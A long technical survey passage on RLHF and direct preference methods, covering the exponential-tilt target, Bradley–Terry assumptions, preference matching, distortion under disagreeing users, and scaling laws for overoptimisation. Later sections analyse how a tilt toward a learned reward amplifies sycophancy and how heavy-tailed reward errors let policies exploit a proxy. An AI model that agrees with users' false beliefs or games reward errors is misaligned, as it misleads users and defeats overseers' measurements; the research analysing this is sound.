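Raheja and Pochhi classify the growing number of direct methods by how they relate rewards to preferences, how they limit departure from the reference model during training, and where their data come from. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, an implicit KL penalty and a fixed dataset. The classification helps locate the source of a failure. For instance, problems with undefeated responses come from the preference model, and those with uncompared responses come from the data.

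Their mathematical unification is looser. They write the loss as a function of βh, where −log σ(βh) gives DPO and (βh − 1)² gives IPO. They call this function Ψ and attribute the scheme to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, whose Ψ instead transforms the probability of winning. Their version of IPO also pulls the gap towards 1/β instead of 1/(2β), so the same β gives twice the tilt in log-odds. The formula doesn't cover every method they list under it. For example, KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SimPO has no reference model.

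In *PIPA*, Li, Wang and Liu present DPO and KTO as maximum likelihood estimation with different constraints on the prior distributions. This lets them handle paired data, unpaired data and labels for single steps of an answer in one framework. Two methods they derive from it improved results by 3 to 10% on the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH. These problems have checkable answers, so the gains are weak evidence of how well the methods would work for preferences on which people disagree.

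## What does the target assume about the people whose preferences are used?

The formula for π* works with any reward. But a reward fitted to comparisons describes people only if they all share one reward and their choices vary around it with logistic noise. The odds between two responses must also not depend on which other responses are available, and the size of a reward difference must still be meaningful after we divide it by β. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

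### One reward, logistic noise and fixed odds

Suppose 70% of choices favour response A over response B. Each person might choose A 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always choose A and the rest always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model fits both cases with the same reward, because it uses only the share of choices.

Treating many people as one causes errors once there is a third response. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Everyone's reward for B is 1 higher than their reward for A, but half of them place C 3 units above B and the other half place it 3 units below. In the pooled comparisons, B beats A 73.1% of the time and C beats B half the time. A single reward that fits these two results predicts that C beats A 73.1% of the time. C actually beats A 55.1% of the time, because the first half choose C over A 98.2% of the time and the second half only 11.9%,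 so no single reward fits all three pooled results.

The choice of the logistic function also affects the target. If the noise had a normal distribution, a 99% preference would correspond to a reward gap 4.4 times that of a 70% preference, compared with 5.4 times under the logistic model. Suppose the reference model gives the two responses in each pair equal probability, and we scale the normal model's rewards so that the target reproduces the 70% preference. The target then reproduces the 99% preference as only 97.7%.

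The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made fixed odds an axiom of individual choice in 1959. The axiom is doubtful when some options are near-copies of others. Suppose people are evenly split between "I would suggest coffee" and "I would suggest tea", and we add a second wording of the tea answer that they like just as much. If we weight all three responses by their exponentiated rewards alone, tea gets two-thirds of the probability, though nobody's taste has changed. The tilt avoids this if the reference model corrects for the number of wordings by dividing tea's probability between them.

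### Vote shares and the scale of the reward

If 70% of people prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(7/3) ≈ 0.847. The target multiplies the reference odds of A against B by (7/3)<sup>1/β</sup>, so A's share of the two depends on β and on the reference model:

| A's share under the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.6% | 37.7% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
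| 90% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 99.998% |

With an even reference, the target reproduces the 70–30 vote for A over B only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, B gets about 0.02% of the probability, although 30% of people prefer it. Lowering β reduces the influence of the reference model but exaggerates the majority, and no single value of β avoids both problems. If the reference gives A 60%, the target gives A 70% at β ≈ 1.92. If the reference gives A 90%, no positive β brings A to 70%, because every positive β raises A's share further.

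The calculation assumes that the reward model has the right scale. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that β can correct a wrong scale. For example, if regularisation has shrunk every reward gap to a tenth of its true size, β = 0.1 restores the 70% share. But they expect reward models to overfit, which usually makes the gaps too large and calls for a β above 1. A developer can tell which correction is needed by comparing the reward model's predicted preferences with choices it was not trained on. Standardising the rewards, as Ziegler and colleagues did, discards the scale set by the comparisons, so β no longer has a fixed relation to vote shares.

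### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues call the gap between vote shares and the target an algorithmic bias, because it remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model virtually ignores a minority's preference. To show why proportions matter, they describe a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. Its decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

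Their alternative, preference matching, aims for the policy

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

Under this policy, the relative probabilities of any two responses equal their vote shares. To find an objective that leads to it, they add an unknown regulariser R to the reward and maximise Σπᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)) over the k possible responses to a prompt. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another changes nothing, so rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) is the same for every response. The matching policy has rᵢ = log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this, and recognising the other two terms as the derivative of πR(π), gives

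$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log\pi + c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants don't affect the optimum because they add C₁ + kC₂ to the average under every policy. The remaining term averages to the policy's entropy, so the objective is the mean reward plus the entropy, where the entropy has a weight of exactly 1.

This is the maximum entropy objective from control theory with β = 1, so preference matching keeps the exponential tilt but uses a uniform base distribution. Xiao and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty towards a non-uniform reference can't give the matching policy for all rewards. Other divergences from the reference model don't remove the bias either, because the target still depends on the reference probabilities.

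A uniform base brings back the problem of near-copies. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, and there is one way to suggest coffee but ten equally good ways to suggest tea. The matching policy gives each tea answer three-sevenths of the coffee answer's probability, which matches the votes between those two texts. But the ten tea answers together get 81% of the probability, so the policy doesn't match the votes between the two opinions.

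A uniform base also includes gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, its perplexity was 2,344 under the matching objective and about 7 under the standard one. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives each token of its text, so a high value usually indicates unnatural writing. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 under the matching objective and 5.48 under the standard one.

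They therefore switched to a conditional version, which uses the entropy bonus where the reference probability is above a threshold and the usual KL penalty, with β = 1, where it is below. They define the threshold for whole responses and tested values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Hardly any long response has a probability as high as 0.1, so this version would be almost the same as the standard objective. The values make more sense for single tokens. If the threshold applies to tokens, the target guarantees matching only between responses with no token below it, and few long responses meet that condition.

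Xiao and colleagues used a public dataset with 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they drew two responses and measured the KL divergence between the language model's relative probabilities for them and the reward model's predicted preference. The average fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. They describe this as a 29% to 41% improvement in alignment with human preferences, but they tested agreement with a reward model, not with people. The best OPT result also used β = 0.1, while their theorem requires β = 1. At that setting, the best value was 0.89, compared with 1.17 for standard training.

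Response length can also affect the measured divergence. The OPT models trained to match preferences wrote responses averaging 229 to 257 tokens, while those trained in the standard way averaged about 110 or fewer. Long texts have much lower probabilities than short ones. If most of a model's responses are similar in length, their probabilities differ less, which can lower the divergence even if the opinions expressed stay the same.

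The same problem weakens the evidence for preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model's probability split between two sampled responses was usually close to 0 or 100%, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this. If tokens have an average probability of one-half, a response that is 50 tokens longer is about 10<sup>15</sup> times less probable. But the longer response may be one of a huge number of long answers that express the same view. To find out whether a model gives almost no probability to a minority view, one has to add up the probabilities of all the answers that express it.

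### When should a model reproduce the vote?

The objection to sampling from a posterior also applies to preference matching, because people usually want the best answer, not a random draw from the votes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes RLHF as a shift of the whole model towards acceptable output. The tilted model is at least as likely as the reference model to produce a response above any given quality threshold. This result assumes that the score is correct and compares the tilted model with the reference model rather than with preference matching, so it supports the objection only indirectly.

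Matching the split in users' preferences can give fewer of them the answer they prefer than always giving the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of users always prefer A, 30% always prefer B, and the model can't tell them apart. If it gives A 70% of the time, users get the answer they prefer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If it always gives A, that probability is 70%. If the 30% are mistaken, as they may be on an arithmetic question, matching is worse still, because it teaches the model to reproduce their errors. Xiao and colleagues accept this point and ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

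The case for matching is strongest when the user needs the distribution itself. A researcher who uses a model to simulate survey answers needs realistic proportions, so a model that always gives the majority's opinion is useless. Matching also spreads disappointment more evenly, since a model that always gives A never serves the 30% who prefer the other option. But for recommendations and contested questions, one response can often describe both options and state how many people prefer each. An answer that states the customers' split would serve the restaurant chain better than a dish drawn at random in proportion to it.

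### Preferences as evidence about an ideal model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from the distribution we want instead of a reward. It assumes that there is an ideal language model q, and that people prefer the response that q is more likely to give:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \frac{q(y_1\mid x)^\gamma}{q(y_1\mid x)^\gamma + q(y_2\mid x)^\gamma}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with γ log q as the reward, so q is proportional to e<sup>r/γ</sup>. At γ = 1, q is the preference-matching policy. In practice γ is usually between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, if A is preferred to B 70% of the time, the ideal model gives A 84.5% of the pair's total probability. The comparisons determine r but not γ, so the developer has to choose γ, just as they choose β in RLHF.

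The argument for this approach concerns what happens as data accumulate. A regulariser should normally matter less when there is more evidence. But if β stays fixed in RLHF, the reference model keeps its influence however many comparisons people make, and if β shrinks to zero, the target collapses onto the responses with the highest reward. Under the new assumption, training can approach q without either problem. The paper proposes three objectives:

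- **Preference maximum likelihood** is the DPO loss without the reference model. In practice, a separate KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.
- **Preference distillation** first trains a reward model, then fits the policy's predicted preferences to those of the reward model on pairs of responses.
- **Reverse KL minimisation** adds an entropy bonus of weight γ to the usual RLHF objective.

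The third objective has a target that we can write down by collecting the logarithms:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

The entropy bonus flattens the reference model as well as softening the reward. With the 70% preference for A and a reference model that gives A a probability of 90%, the target gives A 72.5% at γ = 1 and β = 0.1. Without the entropy bonus, the same β gives A 99.998%.

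For all three objectives, the paper proves that KL(q‖π) is at most a constant divided by n, the number of comparisons, so doubling the data halves the bound. The proofs set β to zero and assume that q belongs to a finite set of candidate models, that log-probabilities are bounded, and that the compared responses cover the alternatives well enough. The constant grows exponentially with the bound on log-probabilities, which can be very large for whole responses, so the theorem is little help in estimating how much data a real model needs.

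The upper bound on error for reverse KL minimisation can be smaller than the one for preference maximum likelihood, because the first bound depends on how well the data cover the reward models, which may be a simpler class than the policies. *Beyond RLHF* presents this as theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO. Comparing upper bounds cannot show that RLHF is better, since the method with the larger bound may still have the smaller error.

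In the tests on summarisation, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. The three methods had slightly higher win rates than the existing methods they resemble:

| Method and its counterpart | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood / DPO | 49.1% / 47.3% | 59.0% / 55.6% |
| Preference distillation / REBEL | 73.8% / 71.0% | 83.9% / 82.5% |
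| Reverse KL / RLHF | 73.0% / 72.0% | 84.0% / 82.0% |

REBEL fits the policy's log-ratio gaps to differences in a learned reward. On general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, preference maximum likelihood scored 53.2% against DPO's 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers and scores are corrected for length. The two were practically equal on MT-Bench, which also uses a language model as the judge.

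These results show that the objectives work, but they don't test whether preferences reveal an ideal distribution, because a judge who picks the better of two answers doesn't measure how often a model gives each. Won and colleagues found that the log-ratio explains real preference data better than a reward without a reference model, which counts against the assumption that preferences reveal such a distribution. Near-copies and differences in length are also problems for this assumption. If people like a one-word answer and a particular long essay equally, the ideal model must give both the same probability, even if a million other essays are just as good.

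Sharifnassab, Ghiassian and colleagues (2024) had already used the same preference loss in *Soft Preference Optimization*, with α in place of γ and a KL penalty over the model's whole output. They prove that the preference loss alone has a single minimum, at the softmax of r/α, if data is unlimited, the policy can represent any distribution, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. A developer can therefore use α to set the spread of the answers even without the KL penalty. Adding the penalty generally moves the optimum away from this softmax. They also say that the method doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It can run without that assumption, but its predicted preferences come from one probability per response, so, like a reward, it can't reproduce a cycle of preferences.

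### Disagreement and average utility

All these targets still treat the comparisons as if they came from one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well training on pooled comparisons serves people who disagree. In their model, user i has a utility uᵢ(y) between 0 and 1 for each response, and compares responses by a personal Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_i(y_1\succ y_2) = \sigma\big(s\,[u_i(y_1)-u_i(y_2)]\big)$$

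The number s describes how reliably people choose what they value more. At s = 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s, but it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. It is the worst case of this ratio over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. If the KL divergence from the reference model is limited, the limit applies to both policies.

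Some distortion is unavoidable because a choice reveals little about how strongly a person feels. Suppose s = 5 and about 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other response. The minority nearly always chooses A, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so every response, including A, wins exactly half of its comparisons. A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. If each user makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish A from the rest, and when there are many responses, a method will almost always pick one of the worse ones.

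Making the majority's utility very small gives the general lower bound on distortion for large sets of responses:

$$D(s) = \frac{s/4}{\sigma(s)-\tfrac12} = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

This is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5.0 at s = 10. Users who each make several comparisons could in principle reveal more, but the bound still holds for RLHF and most well-behaved voting rules. Whether it is a failure depends on the goal. Under average utility, the strong preferences of a fifth of users can outweigh the weak preferences of the other four-fifths. Someone who thinks each person should count equally, however strong their preferences are, may not object to a tie.

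Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. They assume that a policy can take any form, so DPO has the same results as RLHF.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about s for large s, at most D(s)² | at least exponential in s |
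| Nash learning | D(s) | D(s) |

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the largest share of wins. This response can't be arbitrarily bad, so the distortion stays below D(s)². A KL limit may rule out that response, leaving only responses whose rewards are less reliable.

An example at s = 10 shows how this goes wrong. One user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from B and 0 from A and C. The others get 1 from C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which almost always wins. But B beats C 0.025% of the time and A beats C only 0.022% of the time, because of the few users who prefer B. If direct comparisons of A and B are rare enough, the fitted reward is therefore higher for B, even though A would beat B 73% of the time.

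This does no harm if the model can answer C. But suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between A and B, and C is so improbable that the KL limit prevents the policy from using it noticeably. With a limit of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the policy can put nearly all its probability on either A or B. RLHF puts it on B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, while A has 0.1, so the distortion is about 500.

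Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares policies within the KL limit directly with one another. The proof of its bound is short. If U denotes average utility, the shape of the logistic function implies that the pooled probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ satisfies

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{s}{4}\,U(y_1) - \big(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(y_2)$$

Let y₁ come from the Nash policy and y₂ from the policy with the highest average utility within the limit. The Nash policy wins at least half the time on average, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging the right-hand side then shows that the best policy's utility is at most D(s) times that of the Nash policy. The argument works for any limit that defines a closed convex set of policies, not just a KL limit. The bounds also hold for training with a KL penalty if we compare the trained policy with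 policies no further from the reference model.

These are worst cases, and the exponential bound for RLHF relies on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model gives. If developers choose pairs of responses that are correlated, the distortion can be unlimited at a fixed s. But developers often draw both responses from the reference model or something close to it. Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion of RLHF in that case can be at least about s when s is large, and leave open whether it can be much worse.

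## What does the tilt do with errors in the reward?

A learned reward is never exactly right, because the data are limited, labellers make mistakes, and a single reward may be unable to describe people who disagree. The target multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponential of the reward divided by β, so errors in the reward are exponentiated too. If the reward model overrates one response by δ, that response's odds against any correctly rated response are e<sup>δ/β</sup> times what they would be under the correct reward.

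Suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and every true reward is 0, but the reward model gives this response a 3. At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the response's weight by e<sup>6</sup> ≈ 403, and the target gives it about 29% of the probability. The same error leads to 2% at β = 1 and practically 100% at β = 0.1. Underrating the response would do little harm here, because it can remove at most the original 0.1%. The error δ can be very large for a response that has never lost a comparison, unless the fit is regularised.

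### How a trait spreads under the tilt

Let g(y) be any numerical trait of a response, such as its length, or 1 if it contains a false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the target is the reference model's average of g·e<sup>r/β</sup>, divided by Z. Since Z is itself the reference model's average of e<sup>r/β</sup>, subtracting the original average of g leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

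This equation is exact for any tilt strength. When the tilt is weak, the right-hand side is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, so a trait becomes more common if it correlates with higher reward among the reference model's responses, whatever the reason for the correlation.

The identity also applies to the error. Suppose the reward is the true reward plus an independent error that averages zero under the reference model. Positive errors increase a response's weight, so the error averages more than zero under the target. Even if a developer tests the reward model on the reference model's responses and finds no overall bias, it will overestimate the reward on average after training.

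### Sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the identity to a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let g be 1 if the response agrees with it and 0 if the response corrects it. Write m₁ for the average of e<sup>r/β</sup> among the reference model's agreeing responses and m₀ for the average among its corrections. If p is the reference model's rate of agreement, the change under the target is

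$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Equivalently, the tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

These averages give the most weight to the highest rewards, so the direction of the change can depend on β. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Every correction gets a reward of 1. One in a hundred of the agreeing responses gets a reward of 3, and the others get 0.

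| β | m₁ | m₀ | Agreement under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.72 | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.02 | 7.39 | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 1,629 | 54.6 | 88% |

The average reward is 1 for corrections and 0.03 for agreement, so a weak tilt reduces sycophancy. At β = 0.25, the tilt is strong enough that the rare charming responses dominate. A test at one tilt strength therefore doesn't show what will happen at another.

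Shapira and colleagues add that the effect nearly disappears when the reference model is confident of the facts, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds only for weak tilts. In the opening example, p is 0.001, but the target still raises it to 29% because m₁ − m₀ is about 402.

They trace such a reward back to the comparisons. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response affect the gap between the two groups' mean rewards. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this gap equals the average log-odds that labellers choose agreement in such pairs. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten but only 1% of the time against the tenth, it wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are −0.09. When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, agreeing responses still have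 the higher mean reward if the average log-odds are large enough relative to the model's prediction errors. With errors averaging 2 percentage points and all probabilities between 10% and 90%, an average above 0.22 is enough, which corresponds to labellers choosing agreement about 55% of the time.

Labellers may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture from the second possibility that reward models are more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the responses, but they haven't tested this.

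One experiment measured how often public reward models favour agreement. Each prompt combined a factual question with a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to it. Agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and correcting responses had the higher mean on the rest. The model was instructed to agree or correct, so its spontaneous responses may have a different spread of rewards.

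In a second test, the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and used best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher mean reward, and rarer on the others. The theory predicts this, but selecting by a reward that favours agreement would almost inevitably make agreement more common. It is more informative that the gap predicted the direction of the change even though it came from a different model's responses.

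Their proposed correction asks for the policy closest to π* among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. This is an I-projection, so the solution is again an exponential tilt. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

$$c(x) = \max\big\{0,\ \beta\log(m_1/m_0)\big\}$$

In the opening example, if we count the overrated response as the agreeing one, the penalty c is exactly 3, the size of the error. But the penalty is the same for all agreeing responses. In the table's last row, a penalty of about 0.85 brings agreement back to 20%, and almost all of that 20% now consists of the charming responses that were one in a hundred before.

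The method also needs a way to detect agreement and a way to recognise prompts that contain false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors. They do not test the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

### Errors with heavy tails

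How much a small KL divergence limits the damage depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e<sup>−ct</sup>. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy reward U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

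They prove that if U has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The construction gives probability 10/t to responses with a proxy reward above t, and otherwise copies the reference model. This adds at least about 10 to the mean, whatever t is. If P(U > t) is the original probability, the cost is roughly

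$$\frac{10}{t}\log\frac{10/t}{P(U>t)}$$

The logarithm grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy, so the KL divergence goes to zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the KL divergence doesn't fall.

| t | Probability given to rewards above t | KL if P(U > t) = 1/t² | KL if P(U > t) = e<sup>−t</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
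| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference model can't have a much higher mean true reward. The proxy reward can therefore rise by 10 or by 10,000 while users get practically what they had before.

In this idealised case Z is infinite for every β, so the exponential target doesn't exist. Kwa and colleagues therefore don't claim that training must end in one of their low-KL policies. They think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit under an ordinary KL penalty, and true reward may or may not increase as well.

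They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. Once the proxy reward is large, reducing the quality of normal responses lowers the proxy reward only slightly and leaves more of the fixed divergence for more extreme errors. Unlike the theorem, this is an informal argument about a toy model.

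Real systems limit the length of responses, so Z is finite, and the problem appears instead as a sudden change in the target as β falls. Suppose one response in a billion has a reward of 50 by mistake and all the others have 0. The mistaken response gets 1.7% of the target's probability at β = 3 and 98.6% at β = 2. A developer who lowers β in steps might see no warning before the change.

A light-tailed error is much less dangerous if it is also independent of the true reward. The weight e<sup>(V+X)/β</sup> is then a product of one factor for V and one for X, so the distribution of true reward under the target is the same as if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that V has no upper bound. This limit makes sense only if the tails are thinner than any exponential, since otherwise Z becomes infinite at some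 positive β. The error still increases the KL divergence, because the target also favors responses with high X. If V and X are normal with equal variances, the divergence doubles for the same gain in true reward. At a fixed divergence, the gain is 71% of the gain from an exact reward.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar result without KL divergence, when only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold are kept. If the true reward V and the error X are independent, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to its value before filtering if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, and grows without limit if the error's tail is thin enough.

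They then examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random token strings was ambiguous, with one outlier. A search for strings with extreme rewards found one that scored 2.24, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the mean reward by less than 0.03.

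This is reassuring about these two reward models, but it concerns the tail of the reward, whereas the theorems concern the tail of the error, which nobody can observe without the true reward. A sample of 16,000 contains little information about kinds of response rarer than one in 16,000, and a tilt of 10 nats can make those common. Kwa and colleagues also think that independence probably fails in practice.

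### When more optimisation lowers the true reward

If the error depends on the true reward, the true reward can rise at first and then fall, even with light tails. The covariance identity has a version for small changes in strength. With h for the true reward and π<sub>λ</sub> for the target at λ = 1/β,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[h] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(h, r)$$

As the tilt strengthens, the average true reward rises as long as the true and learned rewards have a positive covariance under the current target, and it peaks when this covariance reaches zero. Suppose the reference model gives ordinary responses 89.9% of its probability, good ones 10% and flawed ones 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model gives the flawed ones 3.

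| β | KL from reference | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.33 | 4.77 | 2.39 | −0.55 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured curves of this shape and made the term "overoptimisation" common. Measuring a true reward takes a great many human labels, so they used a synthetic set-up in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later declined, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. For reinforcement learning they fitted

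$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and of its dataset. On this curve the gain peaks at d = e<sup>a/b − 1</sup> and is back to zero when d is e times as large, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Methods without a reward model show the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard to evaluate DPO and similar methods. The formula fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The results therefore support the rise and fall, but not the logarithm in particular. The decline remained after correcting for response length.

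How much optimisation a reward model can bear should depend on how much data went into it. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived such a relation from a simple model. The gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, any response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the developer has M comparisons and a budget of K nats. The gain in gold reward then satisfies

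$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K is again the square-root law for normal rewards. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other responses, so choosing among those others brings no expected gain. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant, and the best of N normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Aouad and colleagues show that a suitable proxy comes within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy labels. They recommend a KL budget of about log(pM).

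The theory predicts that the gold reward will plateau, though, not decline. It assumes the proxy is the expected gold reward given the labels, so on average a policy's proxy reward equals its gold reward, and raising one cannot lower the other. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy rates some responses higher than the data justify.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of responses, using up to 1,000 prompts. To test them, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They applied the exponential tilt directly to these samples, giving each response a weight proportional to e<sup>r/β</sup>, and computed the tilted distribution's gold reward and KL divergence exactly. This tests the target itself, without any error from training a policy. For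 each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward across all tilt strengths.

The peak grew very slowly with the dataset size M. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.1% of the variation in the peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 79.5% for √M and 56.4% for M. A line in log M fit about as well, at 98.8%. For the two larger proxies, √log M fit significantly better than log M, but by less than one percentage point for the largest. The results are good evidence that each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data, but weaker evidence for the square root. The fits for best-of-n were almost the same.

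The divergence on a pool of 8,192 responses cannot exceed log 8,192 ≈ 9 nats, so the test doesn't cover responses rarer than about 1 in 8,192. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed, and, as in the study by Gao and colleagues, they came from a model rather than a person.

### Choosing which responses to check

Extra labels help most where the tilt will go, and the reference model's own responses may hardly ever go there. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a developer who has a cheap judge j, usually another language model, and can afford expert labels for a few responses. The developer uses the labels to recalibrate the judge into a new reward r and then trains against r. If the labelled responses come from a distribution ρ and h is the expert's reward, the regret of the target for r is at most

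$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\;\Big(\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_{r_t}(y)}{\rho(y)}\Big)\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r)$$

where r<sub>t</sub> runs over the mixtures of r and h. The variance is the error that remains on responses like the labelled ones. The middle factor is large if training could make some response common that ρ almost never produces.

Since h is unknown, they assume that both h and r lie within some distance of j, and choose ρ to make the middle factor as small as possible in the worst case. The solution is the envelope: for each response, take the highest probability it has under any target in this set, then normalise. It depends only on s, the response's probability under π_j, the target for the original judge. Before normalisation it is

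$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\sigma(s)/\beta}}$$

where σ(s) is the largest error the developer allows for such a response. If σ(s) is 3β throughout, responses with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01 get envelope weights of 0.95 and 0.17. Labelling thus starts from what the judge would lead to and gives its rarer responses more attention.

Dandapanthula and colleagues show how many labels this saves when there is one good response and K bad ones that the judge overrates. If the bad responses share a total probability ε under the reference model, finding them all by sampling from that model takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels. Sampling from the envelope takes about K log K, and no other distribution can improve on that by more than a constant factor. In their simulations, harmless rare responses increased the number of labels needed, because the envelope can't distinguish them from harmful ones in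 advance.

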